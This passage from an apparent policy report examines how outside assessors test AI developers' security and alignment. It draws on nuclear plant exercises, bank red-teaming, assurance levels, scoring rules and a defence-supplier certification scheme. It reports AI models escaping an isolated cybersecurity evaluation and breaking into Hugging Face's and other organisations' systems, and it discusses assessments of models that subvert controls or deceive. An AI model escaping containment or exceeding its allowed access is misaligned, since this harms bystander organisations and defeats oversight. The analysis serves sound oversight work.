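These figures are only a rough measure of the effect of preparation. Plants that prepared for the exercise may have been better run in general. The records were also incomplete. If 52 of the first 55 evaluations used extra guards, at most 28 of the 80 can have taken place without them, so at least seven of the 35 in the second row must be in the wrong group. If extra guards help, this error would make the ordinary defences look better than they were, and the failure rate on a normal night could have been higher than 54%.

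After the exercise, a plant could send the extra guards home, because the NRC could hold it only to its security plan, which had never included them. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, also gave up to a year's notice and let sites strengthen their defences, but it made any improvement a permanent part of the site's security plan and sent inspectors back to check. This approach was better because preparing for the test then does some lasting good.

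GAO found other weaknesses besides notice. Off-duty guards and plant managers played the terrorists, usually with rubber guns, and some of them had an interest in losing. The NRC also never tested plants against the full set of attacker abilities they were supposed to defend against. The official in charge explained that too many plants would have failed and that this might have ended the programme, which no law required. A voluntary scheme for AI developers could come under the same pressure, because an assessor who needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to make the test easy.

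In November 2000, the NRC barred plants from adding guards and barriers for the exercises, but it held only eight more evaluations before suspending the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It introduced a new programme in 2004. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that plants now had 8 to 12 weeks' notice and faced a mock attack every three years instead of every eight. The mock attackers had training in military tactics, and both sides used laser equipment that registered hits.

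The new exercises were much better, but GAO staff who watched three of them still saw ways the guards could gain an advantage. The attacks came at predictable times, usually soon after the exercise period opened. During a safety check, an employee made gestures that might have revealed that evening's targets. The plants also supplied the controllers, who followed the participants and helped determine what had happened. One plant used volunteers with no security background for this role. Leaks like these can spoil an exercise even if the notice is short.

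At that plant, attackers got inside the protected area in all three scenarios and may have reached their targets in two. The confusion over who had hit whom was one reason the NRC ordered a repeat. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on security over the next six months. The money paid for raised guard posts, more cameras and the demolition of buildings that gave attackers cover, and the guards then defended the plant adequately. This is one case, but it shows how much an owner may be willing to repair when it knows the exercise will be repeated.

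In April 2026, the NRC decided that after the current three-year cycle it will stop leading the exercises and instead observe a single one conducted by the plant (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Until then, plants will have a larger part in writing the scenarios. The commission also wants to describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, much as the ECB does. The staff's proposals would cut yearly inspection time for the exercises from 287 hours to between 149 and 170 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*).

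The NRC defends the wider overhaul in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, arguing that after 25 years of experience it can meet the same goals with about half the resources. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), calls the replacement a "stage-managed event" with an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. GAO's findings support his concern about conflicts of interest, since many of the old problems arose where plants supplied the attackers or controllers. The commission has told its staff to adjust oversight promptly if security declines, but a decline will be harder to see in exercises that the plants run themselves.

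The risk of someone being shot is a good argument for giving nuclear plants some notice of an exercise. CBS News reported in 2003 that NRC officials feared this could happen in a surprise exercise. AI developers rarely have armed guards protecting their model weights, so most of their exercises don't carry this risk. They can tell only a control team, as banks do.

Fernhill's announced exercise is still worth holding first. For a later, unannounced exercise, the assessor could tell staff only that it will happen sometime in the next six months. Before telling them, the assessor should record how many people are on each shift, how sensitive the alarms are and who can access the weights. Repeating these checks on the day of the exercise and a month afterwards would reveal any temporary improvement. Fernhill could then either make the improvement permanent or retake the test without it.

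### When an exercise does harm

A test on live systems can interrupt payments, crash a server or expose customers' data. The ECB therefore requires the control team to assess the risks before and during the test, and expects the bank to make sure it can restore its systems from backups. The red team's contract should rule out uncontrolled changes to data, attacks on systems outside the agreed scope, and blackmail, threats or bribery. These limits are reasonable, but they leave some attacks untested. RAND lists bribery as a way to steal model weights, and a developer can't conclude from a covert test that its engineers would refuse a bribe.

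In tests of an AI model's hacking skills, the attacker is the model, so the organisers can't rely on it to sign a contract and understand what it forbids, as a human attacker can. Several such tests in 2026 reached organisations that had no part in them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the best-known case. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

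The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it without OpenAI's help, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own testing only on 20 July. Nolan reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these breaches was in April, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

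The developers ran these evaluations themselves, but the risk is at least as great for outside assessors, who may run the same models in computer systems they know less well. They can't rely on telling a model which targets are out of bounds, so the limits have to be technical. Before each series of tests, someone who didn't build the test environment should check that nothing inside it can reach the outside world. The check should be repeated whenever the assessors change the setup or bring in a more capable model, since that model may be able to escape an environment that contained an earlier one.

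The assessors also need to find out quickly if the limits fail. In July, the victim knew about the attack a week before the company whose models had carried it out did. A separate system should monitor all traffic leaving the test environment, and a person on duty should have the authority to disconnect it without asking a manager. If the test is valuable or expensive, that person shouldn't work for the team that wants it finished.

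TIBER-EU's secrecy doesn't solve the problem of bystanders. A bank's control team can call off the bank's own defenders, but it has no influence over a company that the attackers reach by mistake. That company sees what looks like a criminal intrusion and may spend days investigating it. Developers could give a government agency, in confidence, the times and technical identifiers of their most dangerous tests, so that a victim who reported an attack could learn within hours where it came from. The contacts that CISA's participants made in 2024 would help with this. The developer and the assessor should also agree in advance which of them will notify a victim and pay for the damage.

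Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic, because a model may notice that it is isolated and a copy of a company's network never has all the faults of the original. For a gate on a developer's defences, assessors can avoid much of this problem by using human attackers on the live systems and keeping highly capable models in the isolated copy. This provides less evidence of how well the defences would stop an attack by an AI system, but a test of one developer's security shouldn't put another company's systems at risk.

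## What access outside assessors need, and what they have been given

In a TIBER-EU test, an official approves the scope and follows every stage, so a bank can't quietly steer the attackers away from its weak systems. Outside assessors of AI developers rarely have the support of such an official. They usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the same agreement often limits what they may publish, so readers need to know its terms as well as the findings.

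### Terms that affect how far to trust a finding

An assessor's access determines which problems they can find. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because those problems arose much earlier in development. To look for such problems, an assessor needs checkpoints (the versions of a model a developer saves during training) and records of what the model did.

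Other risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Apollo, a lab that evaluates models for safety risks, gives the examples of whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Assessors have to learn about these from internal documents and staff.

Assessors also need enough time to use their access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often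 wrong or left out key details. With several more weeks, the researchers could have read more of the records themselves.

An assessor's accurate answers can still mislead if the developer chose the questions. Brundage and colleagues call one such problem portfolio blindness. A company usually runs many models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, and an assessor who examines only the best-known model may miss a riskier one. In November 2025, OpenAI described its approach as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. Assessors can then choose their methods but have less say in what they test.

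An assessor that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit jobs and industry. They also want someone other than the developer to pay for the most thorough audits.

The terms on which outside assessors can publish their findings have varied considerably during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole post. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws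 in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not disclose the redactions on their own.

A ban on disclosing redactions does more harm than the redactions themselves, because readers who don't know that something is missing will treat the summary as complete instead of reading it cautiously. The July exercise also left a gap that matters for gates, because the assessors had not verified the repairs that OpenAI told them it had made to its production safeguards.

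### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues turn many of these terms into a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which ranks audits by how confident the auditors can be in their conclusions. That confidence depends largely on how much the auditors have to take on trust. The dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon.

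| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside tests of several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to how key systems work, incident records, and interviews in several departments | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
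| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, records that reveal tampering, and inspections at short notice | Very little, mainly that nobody has found a completely new way to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

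The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-4 may eventually be necessary, they think, to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

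They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Even the highest figure is small for a frontier developer, so secrecy and staff time are probably bigger obstacles than money.

Assessors will usually need AAL-2 to judge a gate. Brundage and colleagues describe a hypothetical AAL-1 audit in which auditors test a model for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding concerns only the model, and AAL-1 auditors generally can't detect gaps between documents and practice. In the AAL-2 example, the auditors repeat the company's internal tests and confirm that it followed its release gate. But even AAL-2 auditors could miss an undisclosed training run, so they couldn't fully check a gate required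 before every large run.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026, two developers promised more access than most outsiders had ever had. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded assessors with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access".

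A weaker commitment followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under that wording, a developer could comply while giving assessors far less access than an employee has.

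In November, OpenAI presented its new programme of embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that stronger promise, though he hopes the programme will be a step towards keeping it.

### OpenAI's programme of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Their work mainly concerns alignment, or whether models do what their developers intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detailed terms. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

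| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on later models, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Only employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
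| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would cover monitoring | Unclear; the first phase covers one run | Undefined "agreed access" | Unclear |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Only researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
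| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings as the work progresses |

METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by earning rewards for good results, and read records of what the model did. OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run is a sensible rule because it prevents OpenAI from offering METR its best-behaved model, although smaller runs could have different problems.

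Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a fair compromise, since employees can be mistaken and readers can still learn of a refusal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. These rules are harder to enforce, because an assessor who can't see a document will struggle to tell why it was withheld.

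Transluce has the clearest terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Its staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They can also ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or decline. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions. Other assessors should adopt this publication term because it gives outsiders a record of refusals without exposing secrets.

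Apollo's four-month assessment, with access to training data and selected staff, comes fairly close to AAL-2, while Transluce's six-week assessment looks more like AAL-1. Neither covers the company as a whole, which a full AAL-2 audit would begin to do.

### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly object that this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also think the limits could prevent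 Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. The assessors' own statements also show that their access is limited. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted less and called the pilot a first step.

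The approved lists are probably the most damaging restriction. An employee who has seen a safety problem may be willing to describe it to an outsider in private, but not if their employer hears about the conversation first. OpenAI also has little reason to put its unhappiest employees on the list. The lack of access to Slack matters because old messages show how people reacted to a warning at the time, before they knew anyone would ask. Assessors could partly make up for this with incident records, but staff often write those after the event.

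OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

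Developers also have good reason to be cautious. AI companies fear that embedded assessors could take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, and RAND's work on research ideas suggests that a single conversation could be enough. But a company can manage this risk without choosing whom the assessors meet. It can require them to work on company devices, as METR and Redwood's researchers did in July, and bar them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. OpenAI has included such cooling-off periods in its rules.

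Hardware can protect both sides' secrets when an outside assessor tests a model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which AVERI, an auditing research institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer system that hides its contents even from the operator. Both parties approved the code before the encrypted questions and model weights entered the enclave, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of its run. Google could therefore protect its weights without seeing the questions in advance. The method doesn't help assessors who need to interview staff, for example about why nobody responded to an alarm.

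OpenAI is only partly right that no standard exists. Developers haven't agreed on one, but outside researchers had published detailed conditions two months before the programme began, and METR and Transluce had already started to use an earlier standard, AEF-1. OpenAI could have adopted either as a starting point and explained any exceptions.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and METR's proposal

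The five conditions come from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. It has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories, such as Transluce's chief executive, lead organisations that would do the assessments and would benefit from generous terms. The conditions are still a useful standard because the signatories wrote them before OpenAI announced its programme.

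The programme does best on variety. The signatories want each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, covering a range of risks, and OpenAI chose four. But all four study how models behave or how OpenAI monitors them, and the published scopes don't include the theft of model weights. The programme would therefore provide little evidence for gates like Fernhill's, even if the assessors had full employee access.

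The record on independence is mixed. The signatories don't want assessors to have other significant business with the developer or to accept payment that depends on their findings. Transluce easily meets the payment condition. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should regard it as a supplier to OpenAI rather than an independent assessor.

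The signatories would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Transluce's agreement covers intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could include almost everything an embedded assessor learns. It also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model, so this restriction could keep the findings the public most needs from being published. Transluce will at least give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This largely meets another of the signatories' demands, that assessors be able to communicate freely with those who oversee the company.

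Another condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce a fee, so it can't retaliate by withdrawing one. But the two organisations hope to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details. An assessor in that position might worry that it wouldn't be invited back if its report were harsh.

The programme falls furthest short on access. The signatories want assessors to have the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except for customers' data. They also want assessors to have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's approved lists.

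METR set a similar standard in its October 2026 proposal for assessing alignment, which aims to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents could plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote that assessors would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. That access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the proposal. METR may still learn a lot from checkpoints and records, but it would be harder to work out why a model had learned to misbehave without the training code.

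### Anthropic and the other developers since September

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to supportive posts by the heads of five companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. By early December, OpenAI seems to have been the only one of the five to publish terms for a programme of embedded assessors.

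Anthropic has allowed some outside scrutiny since its pledge. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. The assessment is useful to the public, but one report doesn't amount to a standing programme with employee-level access. Anthropic has also set a target date for producing a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, which is a more modest task than admitting them.

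OpenAI has received most of the criticism partly because it published enough information for critics to compare with its promise. The criticism therefore does not show that assessors have better access elsewhere. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and to say plainly that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

The pledges would be easier to enforce if the developers wrote them as gates. "Employee-like access" names no date, no judge and no particular employee, and a junior designer sees much less than the head of safety research. A testable version for an invented developer might read:

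> By 1 April 2027, researchers from at least two outside organisations will have the same access to code, training records and internal messages as the developer's senior safety researchers, except to customer data. They may speak privately to any employee who agrees. A named standards body will test the access on site and publish a list of every request the developer has refused. If the developer misses the date, it will not begin a larger training run until the standards body confirms that the assessors have this access.

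The developer might object that its messages contain trade secrets unrelated to safety. It could ask the standards body to remove those secrets before the assessors read the messages, but it shouldn't decide what to remove.

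## How to score an exercise and set a pass mark

Even with good access, an assessor still has to decide whether staff passed the exercise. Suppose staff notice a simulated theft within four minutes and call the right manager, but take three hours to cut the connection. Whether they pass depends on how the assessor rates each task and combines the ratings, and on how often the assessor requires staff to succeed. The developer and the assessor should agree on these rules before the exercise, because once they have seen the results, both will know which rules would suit them.

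### Two scales in use

US emergency planners rate exercises on a four-step scale. It belongs to HSEEP, the programme that FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020) describes. Evaluators divide an objective into critical tasks, write down what they saw, and choose one of the ratings in HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2023):

| Rating | What it means |
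|---|---|
| Performed without challenges (P) | Staff achieved the objective, followed their plans and caused no new problems |
| Performed with some challenges (S) | The same, but staff could have worked faster or more effectively |
| Performed with major challenges (M) | Staff achieved the objective, but they disrupted other work, created new risks or broke their own rules |
| Unable to be performed (U) | Staff did not achieve the objective |

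Three of the four ratings mean that staff achieved the objective. Security staff who stop a theft by shutting down an entire data centre have succeeded with major challenges, so the gate's rules must state whether that is enough to pass. A conditional pass would be a sensible result, allowing the developer to go ahead but requiring it to repair the listed faults by a fixed date.

Evaluators can disagree about what words like "some" and "major" mean. They can reduce this disagreement by defining the ratings for each task in advance, for example by reserving a P for staff who disable the account within 15 minutes. They can also rate separately before comparing notes. For GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), two analysts independently scored the Pentagon's plans on each element, and a third decided when they couldn't agree. Scales with more steps, such as the five-level one for countries'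 health capacities, can show smaller improvements but give evaluators more to disagree about.

International rescue teams go through a different kind of assessment. The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), a UN-supported network, has outside experts classify teams as light, medium or heavy, so that a government accepting foreign help after an earthquake knows what each team can do. A heavy team, for example, must be able to work at two sites at once. The INSARAG (2018) checklist begins with basic questions, such as whether the team has a contact in government who confirms its mandate to work abroad. It has a column for each class of team, one for the assessment method and one for a colour that records the result.

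An AI gate could use the same columns. One list of questions could cover several of RAND's security levels, with more questions applying at each higher level. Stating the assessment method in advance would prevent an assessor from accepting a written policy where the gate calls for a demonstration. A checklist works well for checking whether safety measures are in place, while HSEEP's ratings are better for recording how well people used them.

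### Why averages mislead

Assessors often have to reduce a page of ratings to one result, and the easiest way is to average them. On the exercise form from the Secure Community Network (2024), a security organisation for Jewish communities in North America, the overall rating is the "Average of Points". HSEEP's ratings are words, so an evaluator would have to convert them to numbers first, perhaps from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. If staff easily detect a theft of model weights, alert the manager and disable the account, but can't stop the transfer, they earn 4, 4, 4 and 1. The average is 3.25, which rounds to 3, or "performed with some challenges", even though the thief got the weights.

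Percentages have the same problem. Suppose an assessor tests four routes to a developer's model weights and scores each by the percentage of attacks that staff stop. Developer A scores 90, 90, 90 and 20, which averages 72.5. Developer B scores 70 on every route. A has the higher average, but a thief who discovers A's weak route will use it and succeed 80% of the time, compared with 30% against B.

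A minimum score on every item removes this problem but can be too strict. If the minimum is 70, Developer C fails with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 65, even though it is better than B on three routes and only slightly worse on the fourth. A mixed rule requires a good average and sets a lower minimum for each item.

| Developer | Scores | Average of at least 70 | At least 70 on every item | Average of at least 70, and at least 60 on every item |
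|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 20 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | 70, 70, 70, 70 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | 95, 95, 95, 65 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Strict minimums also become less reliable as the list of requirements grows, because assessors make mistakes. If an assessor has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each requirement, a company that meets all 110 requirements has only a 33% chance of passing them all. A gate with a long list therefore needs an appeals process, a second look at each failure, or some tolerance for minor faults.

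The right rule also depends on whether an attacker can choose between the items. The scores above describe alternative routes, so the weakest one matters most. If they instead described four successive barriers between the thief and the weights, A would be the safer developer. Assuming the barriers work independently, a thief would get past all of A's barriers 0.08% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) and all of B's 0.81% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Real barriers are rarely so independent, since one stolen administrator's password may open several. An assessor who isn't sure whether the items are routes or barriers should treat them as alternative routes. Readers should be equally wary of averages in published scores of AI developers.

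### A mixed pass mark: the US scheme for defence suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's scheme for checking whether its suppliers protect sensitive information. Of CMMC's three levels, Level 2 is the most useful example for a gate. It applies to suppliers that hold information such as technical drawings, and it has 110 requirements, from controlling access to preparing for incidents.

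The programme's federal regulation weights each requirement at one, three or five points, depending on how much harm a failure could do. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses the points for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. A supplier needs to meet every requirement for a final pass. With at least 88 points, or 80%, it can get a conditional pass and win contracts while it fixes what it failed.

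A score of 88 would be a poor pass mark on its own. A supplier could fail to limit access to authorised users, keep logs, repair known software flaws and prepare for incidents, and still score 90, because these four requirements are worth only five points each. The regulation prevents this by also restricting which faults a supplier can fix later. Each must be worth only one point, except for some faults in encryption. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must also be met from the start.

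According to the Department of War, a supplier must close the remaining faults within 180 days. The final pass lasts three years from the date of the conditional one, so repairing faults slowly doesn't delay the expiry date. AI developers should copy this expiry rule and the ban on postponing serious faults. They should be more cautious about copying the 180-day limit, because a frontier developer could train and release a new model in that time. The assessor should set a deadline for each fault, with different deadlines for adding a missing log and constructing a new building.

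The department also lets suppliers that assess themselves check their own repairs. For an AI gate, an outsider should repeat the part of the test that the developer failed. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI showed that a developer may report repairs that no outsider has verified.

### How the rollout fell behind

CMMC is itself a staged programme, and it is badly behind schedule. The department has required suppliers with sensitive information to meet the 110 requirements since 2016. In 2019, its inspector general found that they did so inconsistently. The department created CMMC to check them, and has changed the plan several times:

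| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Phase the scheme in over five years and require certification in nearly all contracts from 1 October 2025 |
| November 2021 | Replace the five levels with three, and let more suppliers assess themselves |
| October 2024 | Adopt the revised scheme, with four phases over three years |
| September 2025 | Start self-assessments on 10 November 2025, outside assessments at Level 2 a year later and government assessments at Level 3 in November 2027, with full implementation on 10 November 2028 |
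| July 2026 | Suspend everything after the first phase for a review |

Full implementation had slipped by more than three years before the suspension. In April 2026, *CMMC in Effect Cybersecurity Compliance Measures*, a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, still told suppliers to expect outside assessments from 10 November. The department suspended that phase on 13 July.

The original design caused the first delay. Suppliers complained that it was complex and expensive, particularly the outside assessments, and small businesses make up about three-quarters of the industry. The department simplified the scheme in 2021, but then needed one set of regulations to establish it and another to put it into contracts. It finished the second in September 2025, almost four years after announcing the new design.

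A shortage of assessors then threatened the next phase. GAO puts the number of defence suppliers at about 200,000. The department expected 35% of them, or about 70,000 companies, to need an outside assessment at Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). By December 2025, the scheme had 92 authorised assessment firms. To assess all 70,000 companies within three years, each firm would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. The 28 other firms seeking authorisation wouldn't have closed the gap.

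GAO reported in March 2026 that the department hadn't planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials said a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't solve the shortage and that frequent use could undermine the whole scheme. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, but four months later it suspended the phase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, reports that the department gave the shortage of assessors and the cost as reasons.

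The cost is harder to judge. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports government estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without outside assessors. Much of that remainder presumably pays for security that the suppliers' contracts already required. The burden on small companies is still real. The head of a five-person company told Congress he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults.

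The department also had new priorities. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* describes a review meant to speed up purchasing and make it easier for small companies to compete. In September, the department told its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that compliance is "a point in time check" and doesn't equal security. By late October, its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold on 18 November, when small suppliers testified at a hearing. They asked the department to mark sensitive information more precisely so that fewer systems would need expensive protection, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

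In the meantime, suppliers assess themselves. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors and so has an interest in the matter, argues that self-assessment has already failed. The inspector general's findings and a recent legal case support that view. On 3 November, two related aerospace companies agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they lacked required protections and submitted inaccurate assessments. *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026) dates the alleged conduct from January 2018 to October 2024. The threat of such penalties may make companies more honest, but this settlement came years after the first alleged failures.

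Removing the deadline seems to have slowed some suppliers but not most. In a survey by Redspin, a company in the CMMC business, 21.9% of respondents said they had delayed or slowed their work, while most were continuing or already had certification, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than the average supplier, so the effect across all suppliers may be larger.

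Frontier AI developers are few and rich, so cost is a much weaker objection to assessing them than to assessing a five-person supplier. They could still run short of assessors, because few people can imitate a state-backed attacker or examine how a model is trained. Whoever writes a gate should count the qualified assessors and ask them how many tests they can run by the proposed date before committing to it.

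### How many successes are enough

One success in an operational exercise may be luck. Evaluators usually express what repeated successes show as two percentages, reliability and confidence. Reliability is the share of attacks that a defence stops. Confidence describes how rarely a defence below the required reliability would pass the test.

Suppose the gate requires 90% reliability at 95% confidence and allows no failures. A defence that stops exactly 90% of attacks has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of stopping two in a row. Its chance of stopping 28 in a row is 5.2%, and its chance of stopping 29 is 4.7%. Staff therefore need 29 successes in a row, since a defence with 90% reliability or less would stop all 29 attacks less than 5% of the time. If the gate allows one failure, staff need to test 46 attacks. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence, with no failures, takes 299 attacks.

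Few developers could run that many operational exercises, so an assessor might set the pass mark at no more than one failure in ten runs. A 90%-reliable defence has a 35% chance of stopping all ten attacks and a 39% chance of missing exactly one, so it passes about 74% of the time. A 70%-reliable defence passes about 15% of the time.

| True reliability | Chance of passing with at most one failure in 10 runs | Chance of passing with no failures in 29 runs |
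|---|---|---|
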